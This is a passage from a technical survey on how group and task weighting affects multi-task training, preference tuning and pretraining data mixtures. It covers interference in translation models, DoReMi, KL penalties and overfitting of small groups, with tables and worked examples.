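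Hu and colleagues prove that a network with ReLU units, a common nonlinear type, can fit $k$ tasks perfectly on $n$ training inputs if it has a hidden layer of width $nk$. Two tasks with 10,000 inputs would need at most 20,000 units. But the construction fits every label exactly, including the noisy ones, so it doesn't guarantee good performance on new data.

### Capacity, inputs and weights

In *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020) study similar networks and ask when training on one task improves held-out performance on another. They find that this depends on the capacity of the shared layer, how similar the tasks' inputs are (which they call task covariance) and the task weights.

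If the shared layer has enough capacity for every task, the best joint solution can be the same as training each task separately. A task with little data then overfits as it would alone, so low training losses can be misleading. A narrower layer forces the tasks to share capacity, which may help or harm them.

Wu and colleagues tested this with an LSTM, an older type of language network, on six text classification tasks. The joint network did best with a capacity of 100 units, while the best separate networks had 1,205 in total. Joint training raised average accuracy from 82.6% to 85.1%, but this was not a Pareto gain, because accuracy fell from 91.5% to 89.5% at recognising subjective sentences and from 85.7% to 78.7% at classifying questions.

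Whether training on one task helps another depends partly on their inputs, even when the two tasks call for nearly the same rule. In one simulation, the correct rules for two tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.96, and each task's inputs varied strongly along only a tenth of the dimensions. Training on the second task helped the first when these dimensions were the same for both tasks, but when they were different, it hurt the first unless the second had a great deal of data. The same could happen with groups of annotators. In PRISM, people from different regions asked about different things, so even a minority that shares the majority's values may gain little from the majority's comparisons.

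Wu and colleagues consider two tasks with the same inputs and the same correct rule, but with noisy labels for the second. Raising the weight of the clean task moves the shared direction closer to the correct rule, which improves performance on new data for both tasks. Robust reweighting would instead raise the weight of the noisy task, because its loss is higher. Their own scheme gives less weight to tasks that fit badly with the directions many tasks share. To test it on chest X-rays, they replaced 20% of the labels for one disease with random ones and trained a model on that disease and a second one together. Over ten such pairs, the scheme beat equal weights by an average of one percentage point of AUC, a measure of how well a model separates sick patients from healthy ones.

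### What happens in larger translation models

The linear theory does not say how large a real network has to be before its tasks stop competing. Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, measured this for translation between English and 15 other languages. They compared the test loss of a model trained on one language pair, $L^{\text{bi}}$, with the loss of a multilingual model on the same pair, $L^{\text{multi}}$:

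$$I = \frac{L^{\text{bi}} - L^{\text{multi}}}{L^{\text{bi}}}$$

A negative value means interference and a positive one means synergy. If the loss is 2.0 for the model trained on one pair and 2.1 for the multilingual model, $I$ is −5%.

In the central experiment, the models learned to translate from English into Spanish along with French, Czech, Russian and Chinese. Spanish had 15 million of the 75 million sentence pairs, or 20%. The results depended on the number of parameters:

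| Parameters | Effect of the other languages on Spanish |
|---|---|
| 11 million | severe interference |
| 44 million | severe interference |
| 176 million | none |
| 705 million | significant synergy |

Adding more data in the other languages made the interference worse in the two small models but often helped the larger ones. The largest model, trained on only 3.8 million Spanish pairs and 32 times as much data in the other languages, had a loss on Spanish more than 10% lower than that of a model trained on Spanish alone.

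The effect of model size depended on the amount of Spanish data. The 176-million-parameter model with 15.2 million Spanish pairs behaved much like the 44-million-parameter model with a quarter as many, and both switched from synergy to interference at the same point. How closely the languages were related made little difference, except when Spanish had only 118,000 pairs. Splitting the same amount of non-Spanish data among 14 languages instead of one also made little difference. For translation into English, only the smallest model showed interference. In image experiments, Royer and colleagues also found that larger networks usually suffered less from joint training.

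Shaham and colleagues then changed the language weights by varying the sampling temperature $T$. At $T=1$, Czech makes up 27% of the training examples and Hindi 0.16%. At $T=5$, a common choice in earlier work, their shares are 11% and 4%. The next table shows BLEU scores for four of the 15 languages. BLEU measures overlap with human translations, and higher is better.

| Model | Czech (52M pairs) | German (4.5M) | Romanian (0.6M) | Hindi (0.3M) |
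|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11M, one language pair | 19.6 | 24.1 | 22.4 | 6.5 |
| 11M, $T=1$ | 16.7 | 15.7 | 15.6 | 4.8 |
| 11M, $T=2$ | 15.5 | 17.6 | 20.4 | 9.1 |
| 11M, $T=5$ | 14.5 | 18.1 | 21.7 | 11.9 |
| 705M, one language pair | 22.9 | 25.8 | 21.4 | 3.8 |
| 705M, $T=1$ | 23.4 | 26.5 | 26.1 | 14.4 |
| 705M, $T=2$ | 23.0 | 28.0 | 26.7 | 14.2 |
| 705M, $T=5$ | 21.9 | 26.7 | 25.8 | 13.6 |

In the small model, each increase in temperature helps the three smaller languages and harms Czech, which is an ordinary trade-off. In the large model, raising the temperature from $T=2$ to $T=5$ makes all four languages worse. Of all 15 languages, 12 score lower and only Finnish, Estonian and Gujarati score higher. A developer who had started at $T=5$ could therefore have improved most languages, large and small, by giving the small ones less weight. Overfitting is the likely reason that even Hindi got worse,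 since at $T=5$ the model sees the same few Hindi sentences about 25 times as often as at $T=1$.

Moderate reweighting was still useful in the large model, though it traded small losses in some languages for much larger gains in others. Going from $T=1$ to $T=2$ raised Turkish from 12.5 to 14.2 and Gujarati from 10.3 to 12.4, while the five largest languages lost between 0.1 and 0.4 points.

For a later study, *Interference Matrix* (2025), Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues trained one small model on each of 83 languages and one on every pair of languages to fill in missing words. They gave each language a million sentences and measured interference the same way as Shaham and colleagues. Of the roughly 6,800 effects of one language on another, all were negative except a slight benefit to Bosnian from Croatian.

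The effects were asymmetric. Welsh did little harm to other languages, but they harmed it badly. Languages with the same script interfered less with each other, while sharing a language family made no clear difference. Similarly, a single similarity score for two groups of annotators could be misleading, because it can't show which group harms the other more.

These models had only two layers, which Alastruey and colleagues chose partly to amplify interference. But interference persisted in 24-layer models trained on 20 million sentences per language. On a test of sorting requests by topic, a model trained only on Greek scored 49.2%. Adding a language rated harmless to Greek in the matrix lowered the score to an average of 44.1%, and adding one rated harmful lowered it to 40.3%.

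Training time may explain some of this. All the small models trained for 10,000 steps and the large ones for 100,000, so if the batches were the same size, a model with two languages trained on only half as many sentences in each as a model with one. The Spanish results are harder to explain this way, because Shaham and colleagues' largest model did better on Spanish even though Spanish made up only a fifth of its training.

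Models for preference tuning are far larger relative to their data. The 176-million-parameter model had about 12 parameters per Spanish sentence pair, whereas a 7-billion-parameter model has about 30,000 per comparison in Community Alignment. The two kinds of training are too different for an exact comparison, but a shortage of parameters seems unlikely to make groups compete when their prompts differ.

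### Why size does not help if the model cannot see the group

In all these studies, the model had information about which task it was doing. Hu and colleagues' networks have a head for each task, and Shaham and colleagues start each sentence with a tag for the target language. A shared model has no such information, so it must make one prediction for both groups, however many parameters it has.

In the earlier example of 90% against 30%, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, giving the model the group label as an input would be a Pareto gain, lowering A's loss from 0.375 to 0.325 and B's from 1.134 to 0.611.

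The benefit would be smaller for most real groups. American political camps differ by about 32 points on gender roles, and with a gap that size, knowing the group would lower the loss for both camps from 0.693 to 0.641. With the 12-point gap on confidence in banks, the loss would fall only to 0.686.

A group label helps little if the model has too few parameters to use it, as in the four-parameter synthetic tests of Ramesh and colleagues. If their group-conditioned Gemma-2B had enough capacity and had been trained to its minimum loss, each country's training loss would have been the same under plain and robust training. The worst group's better test results under robust training must then have come from limited capacity, unfinished training, better generalisation or the robust run's higher learning rate.

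Ramesh and colleagues also intend their method for groups defined by topic, such as mathematics and chemistry. Prompts from different topics hardly overlap, so the model can identify the group from the prompt.

### Labels, separate models and shared policies

Developers can condition a model on the group in several ways. A group label in the prompt leaves all the parameters shared. A head or an adapter adds a small set of parameters for each group, as in the network by Davani and colleagues. The option with the least sharing is a separate model for each group.

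Lee and colleagues offer the broadest comparison, although it covers objectives rather than groups of people. They trained LLaMA-2-7B to balance harmlessness and helpfulness in the proportions a user asks for. The next table gives two of their measures. Hypervolume is the area of possible results that a method's front dominates, and the last column gives the weighted reward for the mix of objectives that the method serves worst.

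| Method | Where the mix enters | Hypervolume | Worst-served mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | words in the prompt | 10.59 | 0.76 |
| Bone Soups | merged weights of separate models | 9.48 | 0.41 |
| Rewarded Soups | merged weights of separate models | 8.79 | 0.29 |
| Panacea | values inside the adapters | 7.72 | 0.32 |
| Rewards-in-Context | target rewards in the prompt | 6.60 | 0.02 |

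The prompt-based model also matched or beat a set of eleven models, each trained for one mix, and it used 9 GPU-hours compared with their 102. One shared set of parameters was evidently large enough to handle these mixes. The table does not prove that prompts work better than adapters, because the methods also differ in other ways. Only the first prompt-based model concentrates its training on the mixes where it performs worst. Rewards-in-Context, which came last, also uses the prompt.

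A model can also fail to learn what the label means. Lee and colleagues tried MO-ODPO, another method that states the mix in the prompt, which trains on pairs of the model's own answers. Its results barely changed with the requested mix, even after more training. MO-ODPO's developers had reported a wide range of results with a larger model and without adapters. Lee and colleagues suspect that the method works only if the original model already responds well to such instructions. In this case, the model would behave like a shared one even with the group in the prompt.

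*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) started from a general reward model and trained a separate copy for each of seven countries on that country's comparisons in PRISM. Average accuracy rose from 58.6% to 62.1%. Accuracy for Mexico rose by more than nine points, but accuracy for South Africa fell from 64.1% to 61.8%. Giving a group its own model removes competition from other groups, but accuracy for that group can still fall, for instance if the model overfits to a small number of comparisons.

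Oh and colleagues got a better result by reweighting individual comparisons within each country. Their method drops many of the comparisons on which the general model already agrees with the annotator, then gives less weight to those on which the two strongly disagree, as these may be errors or extreme views. After tuning, all seven countries did better than with the general model, although South Africa gained only 0.1 points. Compared with ordinary training on each country's data, Chile and New Zealand lost slightly and the other five gained. The main results don't include a model trained on all seven countries together, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from using separate models and how much from training on PRISM at all.

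Another option is a reward model with several expert subnetworks and a router that chooses among them, which *PrefMoE* (2026) tests on simulated control tasks. The extra structure helped only once the annotators varied enough. With comparisons from 10 annotators, the routed model did about as well as a model with a single encoder. When the same number of comparisons came from 100 annotators, the single-encoder model did much worse, while the routed model's performance stayed about the same.

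Group labels can help even when a developer has them only during training and not when the model is in use. Shirali and colleagues simulated users who preferred long, short or medium answers and trained a single policy for all of them. Accounting for each user's type in the training loss, rather than treating all users alike, made the policy agree with the users' average reward on 4.3% more of the test cases. Using the labels this way corrects the distortion from pooling, but the policy still gives all three types the same answer.

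### The KL penalty

The KL penalty holds the model close to the reference model, so it might seem to limit how many groups the model can satisfy. In theory it does something different. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, consider two possible answers, of which a share $p$ of the population prefers the first. They prove that the best policy under RLHF or DPO gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability in the reference model times its share of support raised to the power $1/\beta$. The odds of the first answer are therefore

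$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Developers usually set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. If 80% of people prefer the first answer and the reference model favours neither, a $\beta$ of 0.1 turns odds of 4 to 1 into about a million to 1, so the model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that with no penalty, the model always gives the majority's answer, even when the split is 51 to 49.

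This makes a shared model's answers very sensitive to group weights, for example on the earlier prompt where 90% of the majority prefer answer 1 and 90% of the minority prefer answer 2.

| Majority's weight | Weighted preference for answer 1 | How often the model gives it, $\beta = 1$ | How often the model gives it, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 74% | 74% | 99.997% |
| 0.55 | 54% | 54% | 83% |
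| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.45 | 46% | 46% | 17% |

With a $\beta$ of 0.1, lowering the majority's weight from 0.80 to 0.55 still means the model gives the majority's preferred answer five times out of six. Lowering the weight further to 0.45 reverses the result. Robust reweighting on such a prompt therefore mostly switches the model from one group's preferred answer to the other's, rather than dividing its answers evenly between them.

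The lowest possible DPO loss doesn't depend on $\beta$, although a smaller $\beta$ requires the model to move further from the reference to reach it. To predict a preference of 74%, the model has to raise the log odds of answer 1 over answer 2 by $1.05/\beta$, which is 1.05 when $\beta$ is 1 and 10.5 when it is 0.1. In RLHF, the penalty does limit the raw reward, but it applies to each prompt separately. If a flexible model knows the group, moving far from the reference on one group's prompts doesn't limit how far it can move on another group's. Groups would compete only if the developer capped the total distance from the reference, for example by stopping training at a fixed KL divergence.

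Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty into two parts, one that keeps the model close to the reference model and one that rewards variety. With a suitable setting, the model gives each answer as often as people prefer it. In practice, text quality declined as they approached that setting, and a compromise worked best. They also warn that some disagreement is only noise, and that reproducing it would make the answers worse.

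### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) looks more like the narrow layer in the linear theory. It freezes the model's weight matrices and trains a small correction to each. The correction is the product of a matrix with $r$ columns and a matrix with $r$ rows, where $r$ is the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-64 correction has about 524,000 trainable numbers, or 3% as many as the full matrix. The rank limits how many independent directions the correction can use, so a low rank might make groups compete for them.

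Recent studies give little sign that adapter rank limits preference tuning overall. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites work in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full training in RLHF on LLaMA-7B, and evidence that very low ranks are enough for reinforcement learning. In *BA-DPO* (2026), DPO on a model with half a billion parameters amplified a bias about as strongly with a rank-32 adapter as with full training, once the adapter's learning rate was ten times higher.

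*Hierarchical Alignment* (2025) compares adapters of different sizes and positions in DPO. Putting them in the middle layers gave a slightly lower validation loss than spreading the same number of parameters over all layers. The difference was 0.009 on a Qwen model and 0.006 on a Llama model. Using about three times as many parameters brought no clear further gain.

*Structure Over Scale* (2026) found that raising the rank could make a model collapse abruptly during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Some collapsed models of rank 256 used more independent directions than working models of rank 64, so a lack of capacity can't explain the collapse. A developer who raises the rank to give a minority more capacity also changes how stable the training is, and may mistake the effects of that change for the effects of added capacity.

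None of these four studies reports results by group, and average results can look unaffected by rank even when a small group does worse. There appears to be no direct evidence from 2025 or 2026 that LoRA's rank causes trade-offs between groups. A simple experiment could test this by training group-conditioned models at several ranks and group weights, tuning the learning rate for each, and checking whether the trade-off between the groups' training losses shrinks as rank increases.

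## Underfitting: gains that come from unfinished training

A model with enough capacity for every group can still perform badly for them if training stops too soon. The proof that new group weights can only trade one group off against another assumes that the baseline exactly minimizes its weighted loss. If training stops before that minimum, the baseline is usually off the Pareto front, and training for the same number of steps with other weights may produce a model that is better for every group.

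### Why a different path can help every group

Suppose good answers take two skills. The majority's prompts mostly call for the first and the minority's mostly for the second, but both groups want the same thing from each skill. Let $x$ and $y$ be the model's remaining errors in the two skills, both 1 at the start, and let the losses above their minimum be

$$L_{\text{maj}} = x^2 + 0.2y^2, \qquad L_{\text{min}} = 0.2x^2 + y^2.$$

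One model can bring both losses to zero, so the weights affect the path of training but not where it converges. With a learning rate of 0.1 and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, each gradient step reduces $x$ by 17% and $y$ by 7%. With equal weights, each step reduces both by 12%. The table gives the losses in thousandths.

| Steps | Majority, 0.8/0.2 | Majority, equal weights | Minority, 0.8/0.2 | Minority, equal weights |
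|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 254 | 334 | 505 | 334 |
| 10 | 70 | 93 | 229 | 93 |
| 20 | 10.7 | 7.2 | 50.5 | 7.2 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 0.04 |

Early in training, equal weights help the minority but hurt the majority. Most of the majority's loss comes from the first skill, which the model learns fastest from majority comparisons, and equal weights slow that learning. From step 16 on, equal weights are better for both groups. By step 20, the 0.8/0.2 run has almost eliminated the error in the first skill, and 94% of the majority's remaining loss comes from the second. More majority comparisons now help little, because they correct the second skill only a fifth as fast as minority comparisons do.

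The gradients change in the same way. At the start, their dot product is 1.6, below the majority gradient's squared length of 4.2, so extra weight on the minority slows the majority's improvement. After ten steps at 0.8/0.2, the majority's gradient has shrunk. The dot product is now 0.20 and the squared length 0.14, so extra weight on the minority speeds the majority's improvement. No single step of a given length can improve every group more than a step along the weighted gradient, but twenty steps can, because each step changes where the next one starts.

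The majority gains only if it uses the second skill too. Without the term $0.2y^2$, extra weight on the minority would only slow the majority down. The majority must also be near its plateau, and the number of steps must be fixed. With 33 steps instead of 20, the 0.8/0.2 run would match the minority's result from 20 steps with equal weights and beat the majority's.

The majority's gain should therefore appear partway through training and then shrink as the baseline trains longer. In the example, it peaks at 0.0035 around step 21 and falls to 0.0005 by step 40. If the groups also wanted different things, the gain would eventually become a loss.

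Reward models show similar diminishing returns. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that doubling the number of comparisons raised a reward model's validation accuracy by about 1.1%. If the same held within each group, another 1,000 comparisons would raise accuracy by about 0.2% for a majority with 8,000 comparisons and about 0.6% for a minority with 2,000.

### DoReMi

The best-known gain of this kind comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word of ordinary text. The groups are domains, such as scientific papers or computer code. In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) first trained a small reference model with the dataset's default domain weights. They then trained a second small model, the proxy, with robust reweighting based on its excess loss over the reference model, and averaged the domain weights over that run. Finally, they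 trained a large model with the averaged weights held fixed.

They tested this on The Pile, a collection of 22 domains, using small models of 280 million parameters to set the weights for one of 8 billion. Log-perplexity, the average loss per token on held-out text, fell in all 22 domains, including the 13 that lost weight. These are six of them:

| Domain | Default weight | DoReMi weight | Log-perplexity, default | Log-perplexity, DoReMi |
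|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Pile-CC) | 11.2% | 60.6% | 1.64 | 1.41 |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4% | 5.0% | 1.67 | 1.42 |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% | 1.66 | 1.35 |
| Books3 | 6.8% | 2.2% | 1.65 | 1.42 |
| ArXiv | 10.5% | 0.4% | 1.64 | 1.38 |
| PubMed Central | 10.7% | 0.5% | 1.60 | 1.46 |

The new weights also sped up training. On five language tasks, the large model matched the baseline's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000, and it ended 6.5 points higher. The two small models took 8% as much compute as the large one.

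The baseline had probably not finished training. It processed about 105 billion tokens in 200,000 steps, whereas developers were already training open models such as LLaMA on more than a trillion, according to a blog post about the method (Xie, 2023). But the accuracy gap remained at the last step, and without a longer run we can't tell how much more training would have reduced it.

The large model trained with fixed weights, so robust reweighting was only used to find those weights. The proxy models did train with changing weights, and most were worse than baselines of the same size. The smallest proxy beat its baseline in 19 of 22 domains, but the proxies with 510 million, 760 million and 1 billion parameters beat theirs in none. New models of these four sizes, trained with the proxies' average weights, improved on the baselines in 22, 15, 17 and 19 domains, respectively.

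Two very different sets of weights each improved all 22 domains in the large model, but by different amounts. The 280-million-parameter proxy put 61% of the weight on Pile-CC, while the 1-billion-parameter proxy put 33% on another web collection, OpenWebText2, and only 12% on Pile-CC. The first set lowered the average log-perplexity from 1.64 to 1.40, and the second only to 1.54. Both raised the combined share of the two web collections, from 24% to 71% in the first set and 45% in the second, so the default mix may have contained too little varied text that teaches skills useful everywhere.

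Xie and colleagues suggest a further reason. Very predictable domains need few examples, and so do very unpredictable ones, because the model's initial predictions for them are roughly right. This leaves more training for the domains in between. Their example has three domains and a vocabulary of three words. The first domain always uses the same word, the second uses the words 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and the third picks among them at random. The model initially gives all words equal probability, which is right for the third domain. With 500 examples, DoReMi gave the domains weights of 39%, 61% and 0%, and did better in every domain than equal weights did.

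In preference tuning, a close counterpart is a group that chooses at random. DPO starts by predicting 50%, which already fits that group. Reducing the group's weight does it no harm and can even help it, because its labels can only mislead the model. Reweighting by raw loss instead gives the group more weight. This kind of robust reweighting can also leave every group worse off. When Xie and colleagues left out the reference model and reweighted by raw loss, as Group Robust Preference Optimization does, none of the 22 domains improved over the baseline, and the average log-perplexity rose from 2.32 to 2.62.

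### Replications and criticism

Later comparisons found less consistent gains. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared several weighting methods with equal weights, using models with 160 million parameters trained on six combinations of domains. DoReMi lowered the average perplexity in three combinations and raised it in the other three, by as much as 6.9 points for the combination of web pages, code and Wikipedia. Where the average rose, at least one domain must have got worse, which rules out a Pareto gain. Where it fell, some domains could still have got worse, so the average alone can't establish one.

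Chen, Hu and colleagues attribute the failures to an assumption implicit in DoReMi's updates, that training on one domain helps only that domain. This ignores the transfer between groups that the two-skill example depends on. Their method, Aioli, measures that transfer by spending short stretches of training mostly on one domain at a time and recording how every domain's validation loss changes. It beat equal weights in all six combinations, by an average of 0.27 points of perplexity. A developer could use the same measurement in preference tuning to see whether a short stretch of training on minority comparisons lowers the majority's held-out loss.

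In *DataFlex*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison domain by domain. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on 6 billion and on 30 billion tokens, using either the dataset's natural proportions or DoReMi's weights. The table shows log-perplexity.

| Domain | 6B tokens, natural | 6B tokens, DoReMi | 30B tokens, natural | 30B tokens, DoReMi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
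| CommonCrawl | 4.278 | 4.108 | 3.723 | 3.731 |
| C4 | 4.532 | 4.358 | 3.505 | 3.503 |
| StackExchange | 3.402 | 3.788 | 2.850 | 2.706 |
| Wikipedia | 3.546 | 3.997 | 3.215 | 2.985 |
| GitHub | 2.640 | 3.420 | 3.163 | 2.973 |
| ArXiv | 3.508 | 3.413 | 4.540 | 4.441 |
| Books | 4.778 | 4.661 | 5.329 | 5.214 |

DoReMi improved four of the seven domains with the smaller budget and six with the larger one, where CommonCrawl became very slightly worse. A second method, which adjusts the weights throughout training, improved three domains with the smaller budget and six with the larger. These results need not contradict the prediction that the gain shrinks with longer training, because both budgets are small for a model of this size, and in the two-skill example, too, a trade-off comes before both groups gain.

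However, the two budgets may not be comparable. With natural proportions, the model did worse on GitHub, ArXiv and books after 30 billion tokens than after 6 billion, which is hard to explain if the test data were the same. The original DoReMi results are also odd, because the baseline's log-perplexities all lie between 1.58 and 1.71 even though its domains range from mathematics exercises to emails. Those reported by Liang and colleagues differ widely between domains. The exact size of the gains is therefore uncertain in both studies.

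Other work shows that the best weights depend on how long training lasts, as the two-skill example would suggest. According to *Chameleon* (2025), DoReMi gives ArXiv 25% of the weight if the proxy trains for 1,000 steps, but 6% if it trains for 10,000. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (Yuan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) found that DoReMi's weights swing widely when the model sees each text only once, and that the ranking of domains by loss can reverse when the amount of data grows tenfold. *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025) compared nine earlier ways of mixing data over a range of training budgets. UniMax, a simple rule that spreads training as widely as possible while limiting how often any text repeats, did best.

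The results are similar for supervised fine-tuning, which is closer to preference tuning. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the best mix of instruction-following, mathematics and code differed between budgets of 5, 20 and 200 million tokens. Among 21 mixes, each domain usually did best when its own data dominated, so choosing a mix mostly meant trading one domain against another.

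*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) offers a theory that fits these findings. In this theory, a domain's loss depends on how much of the model's capacity goes to its skills and on how many times each skill has appeared in training. More training reduces only the part of the loss caused by skills appearing too few times, so gains from unfinished training must come from that part.

### Training on the larger task first

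In the two-skill example, ten steps at 0.8/0.2 followed by ten at equal weights lead to the same model as the reverse order. *Order Matters in the Presence of Dataset Imbalance for Multilingual Learning* (Choi, Xin and colleagues, 2023) found that order does matter in translation when one language has far less data than the other.

Researchers trained a model to translate English to French, reset the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule, then trained it on a mixture of French and a second language. They compared this two-phase method with static weighting over the same total number of steps, trying nine weightings and a range of learning rates for both methods. When the second language was Romanian (0.6 million sentence pairs) or Hindi (0.3 million), the two-phase method went beyond the best trade-offs that static weighting achieved, mainly by translating the smaller language better.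 It brought no improvement with Chinese, which, like French, had tens of millions of pairs. Each large language's loss depended on how much of its own data the model had seen, and training on French could not replace training on Chinese.

With static weights, no stopping time suits both French and Romanian, because the model overfits Romanian while it is still improving at French. The two-phase method can train the model on French for as long as necessary and on Romanian only briefly. The best two-phase run gave Romanian half of each batch for 50,000 steps, or about 42 passes over its data. The best static run gave it 40% throughout, or about 300 passes in 450,000 steps. The two-phase model also started on Romanian with skills it had learned from French.

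Choi and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Resetting the optimiser and schedule at the same step of a static run did not produce the gain, and neither did stronger regularisation. The second phase also had to include French, because when they continued on Romanian alone, the model forgot French and did worse on Romanian as well.

The method also worked for a 13-billion-parameter model that learned to fill in missing text in five languages. Starting with English gave the best results in four of them, with large gains for Gujarati, Gaelic and Swahili and a slight one for English. The exception was Hindi, which had about 20 times as much data as the next-largest language.

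The length of the first phase can create a trade-off. In a smaller model trained for a fixed total of 500,000 steps, a longer first phase helped the three smallest languages but harmed English and Hindi. When Choi and colleagues added steps to the first phase of the translation runs without shortening the second, the whole front improved.

A developer could try the same with annotator groups, tuning first on the majority's comparisons and then on a mixture. This is most promising when the minority is small and shares many of the majority's preferences. If the groups want opposite answers to the same prompt, a shared model would have to unlearn some of what it learned in the first phase.

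### Does preference tuning stop too early?

Developers often train a reward model for only one pass over their comparisons. The reward model for InstructGPT trained for one pass at a learning rate of $9 \times 10^{-6}$, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that further passes quickly led to overfitting. *Command A* (2025), a technical report from Cohere, reports that reward-model performance collapsed on a second pass. Cohere instead trained in two stages, first on about 4 million lower-quality comparisons and then on 350,000 better ones.

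Training a reward model for more than one pass over the data does not always hurt it. *RewardBench 2* (2025) notes that several recent projects obtained strong reward models with two or more passes. The reward models in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) were trained until validation accuracy stopped rising, usually after one or two passes, and accuracy did not drop significantly even after five.

After a single pass, the training loss is usually well above its minimum, so the proof doesn't rule out further improvement in training loss. But if a second pass leads to overfitting, more passes can't improve answers on new prompts. The unfinished part of training is learning from new comparisons, which were still improving results in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. A fair test of a longer baseline therefore needs more comparisons, or a higher learning rate on the same ones. The robust run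 by Ramesh and colleagues used a higher learning rate than plain IPO, so it may simply have got further in training.

These results on training length are for pooled data, which can hide a group that is still learning. Suppose the majority's accuracy falls by 0.2 points in the second pass and the minority's rises by 0.8. With an 80/20 split, the pooled accuracy doesn't change, so a developer watching only that figure would stop after the first pass. Separate accuracy curves for each group would show that the minority could still gain.

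### Reading a pair of learning curves

Suppose a developer trains one model with plain DPO and another with robust reweighting, both on a steady supply of new comparisons, and records each group's held-out loss. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Comparisons seen | Majority, plain | Majority, reweighted | Minority, plain | Minority, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.560 | 0.575 | 0.665 | 0.630 |
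| 10,000 | 0.520 | 0.510 | 0.640 | 0.580 |
| 20,000 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.600 | 0.560 |
| 40,000 | 0.480 | 0.490 | 0.570 | 0.555 |

A study that ended at 10,000 comparisons would report a Pareto gain of 0.010 for the majority and 0.060 for the minority. At 40,000 comparisons, the same method produces a trade-off, with the majority losing 0.010 and the minority gaining 0.015. Both groups gained early because the model learned faster, but the majority lost later because the groups want different things.

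Interpolating between the rows suggests that plain DPO needs about 14,000 comparisons to match the majority loss that the reweighted model reaches with 10,000 (0.510), and about 33,000 to match its minority loss (0.580). With 33,000 comparisons, plain DPO would therefore do as well as that reweighted model for the minority and better for the majority. If comparisons are expensive, reaching the same minority loss with less than a third of them is a real benefit, even though it would disappear with more data.

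Each row should come from its own pair of runs. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, so a model saved a quarter of the way through a long run is often worse than one from a run planned to stop there. Using such intermediate models would make the baseline look more undertrained than it would be in a run planned for that length.

If both reweighted curves stay below the plain ones after all four have flattened, unfinished training probably doesn't explain the gap. The plain run may have settled in a worse local minimum, or reweighting may have changed how well the model generalises to new comparisons.

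## Scarce data and overfitting: gains and losses that appear only on held-out data

A group's held-out loss is its training loss plus a generalisation gap, which tends to be larger for groups with little data. The proof that a fully trained model can only trade one group against another covers only the training loss. Extra weight on a small group lowers its training loss, but makes the model go over the same few comparisons more often, which widens the gap. If the gap grows by more than the training loss falls, the group does worse on new comparisons.

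Suppose that with equal group weights the minority has a training loss of 0.45 and a held-out loss of 0.66, and the majority has 0.52 and 0.54. The developer then lowers the minority's weight to 0.3. The minority's training loss rises to 0.52, but its held-out loss falls to 0.61, while the majority's training loss falls to 0.49 and its held-out loss to 0.51. Giving the minority less weight is therefore a trade-off on the training data but a Pareto gain on held-out data. These numbers are invented, but translation models behave in the same way.

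### A small language's best share

Chen and colleagues trained models to translate English into two languages and varied one language's share of each batch from 10% to 90%. When both languages had millions of examples, each improved as its share grew and got worse as its share shrank, which is the usual trade-off. They then cut the data for one of the languages, Chinese, from 10 million sentence pairs to 260,000. Translation into Chinese now improved as its share rose from 10% to 20% and gradually got worse after that, while translation into the other language got worse throughout.

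Their test with German (4.6 million pairs) and Hindi (260,000 pairs) shows both effects. They set each language's share with the sampling temperature $T$, and the second column gives Hindi's share at each temperature.

| $T$ | Hindi's share | German loss | Hindi loss | German BLEU | Hindi BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.41 | 3.20 | 36.6 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 19% | 1.44 | 2.56 | 35.8 | 11.1 |
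| 5 | 36% | 1.55 | 2.51 | 34.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 43% | 1.60 | 2.59 | 33.0 | 11.7 |
| 100 | 49% | 1.68 | 2.69 | 27.1 | 10.0 |

As Hindi's share rises to 36%, Hindi improves and German gets worse, but above 36% both get worse. A developer who started with nearly equal weights could lower Hindi's share from 49% to 36% and gain 7 BLEU points in German and 2.2 in Hindi. PCGrad's losses were 1.42 and 3.18, almost the same as with plain pooling.

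To predict such curves, Chen and colleagues fitted what they call the double power law. For a language with a share $p$ of the batch and $D$ million training examples, the held-out loss is

$$F(p, D) = (0.07p)^{-0.20} + (D^{-0.33} - 0.50)\,(1.18p)^{1.21} + M.$$

The first term falls as the share rises, because more of the model's capacity goes to the language. The second term accounts for overfitting, and it rises with the share and is larger when there are few examples. $M$ is a constant for each language that does not depend on the weights.

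With 260,000 examples, $D^{-0.33}$ is 1.56, so the bracket in the second term is 1.06. Raising the share from 10% to 70% lowers the first term from 2.70 to 1.83 but raises the second from 0.08 to 0.84. The next table leaves out $M$ and pairs the small language with one that has 10 million examples and gets the rest of the batch.
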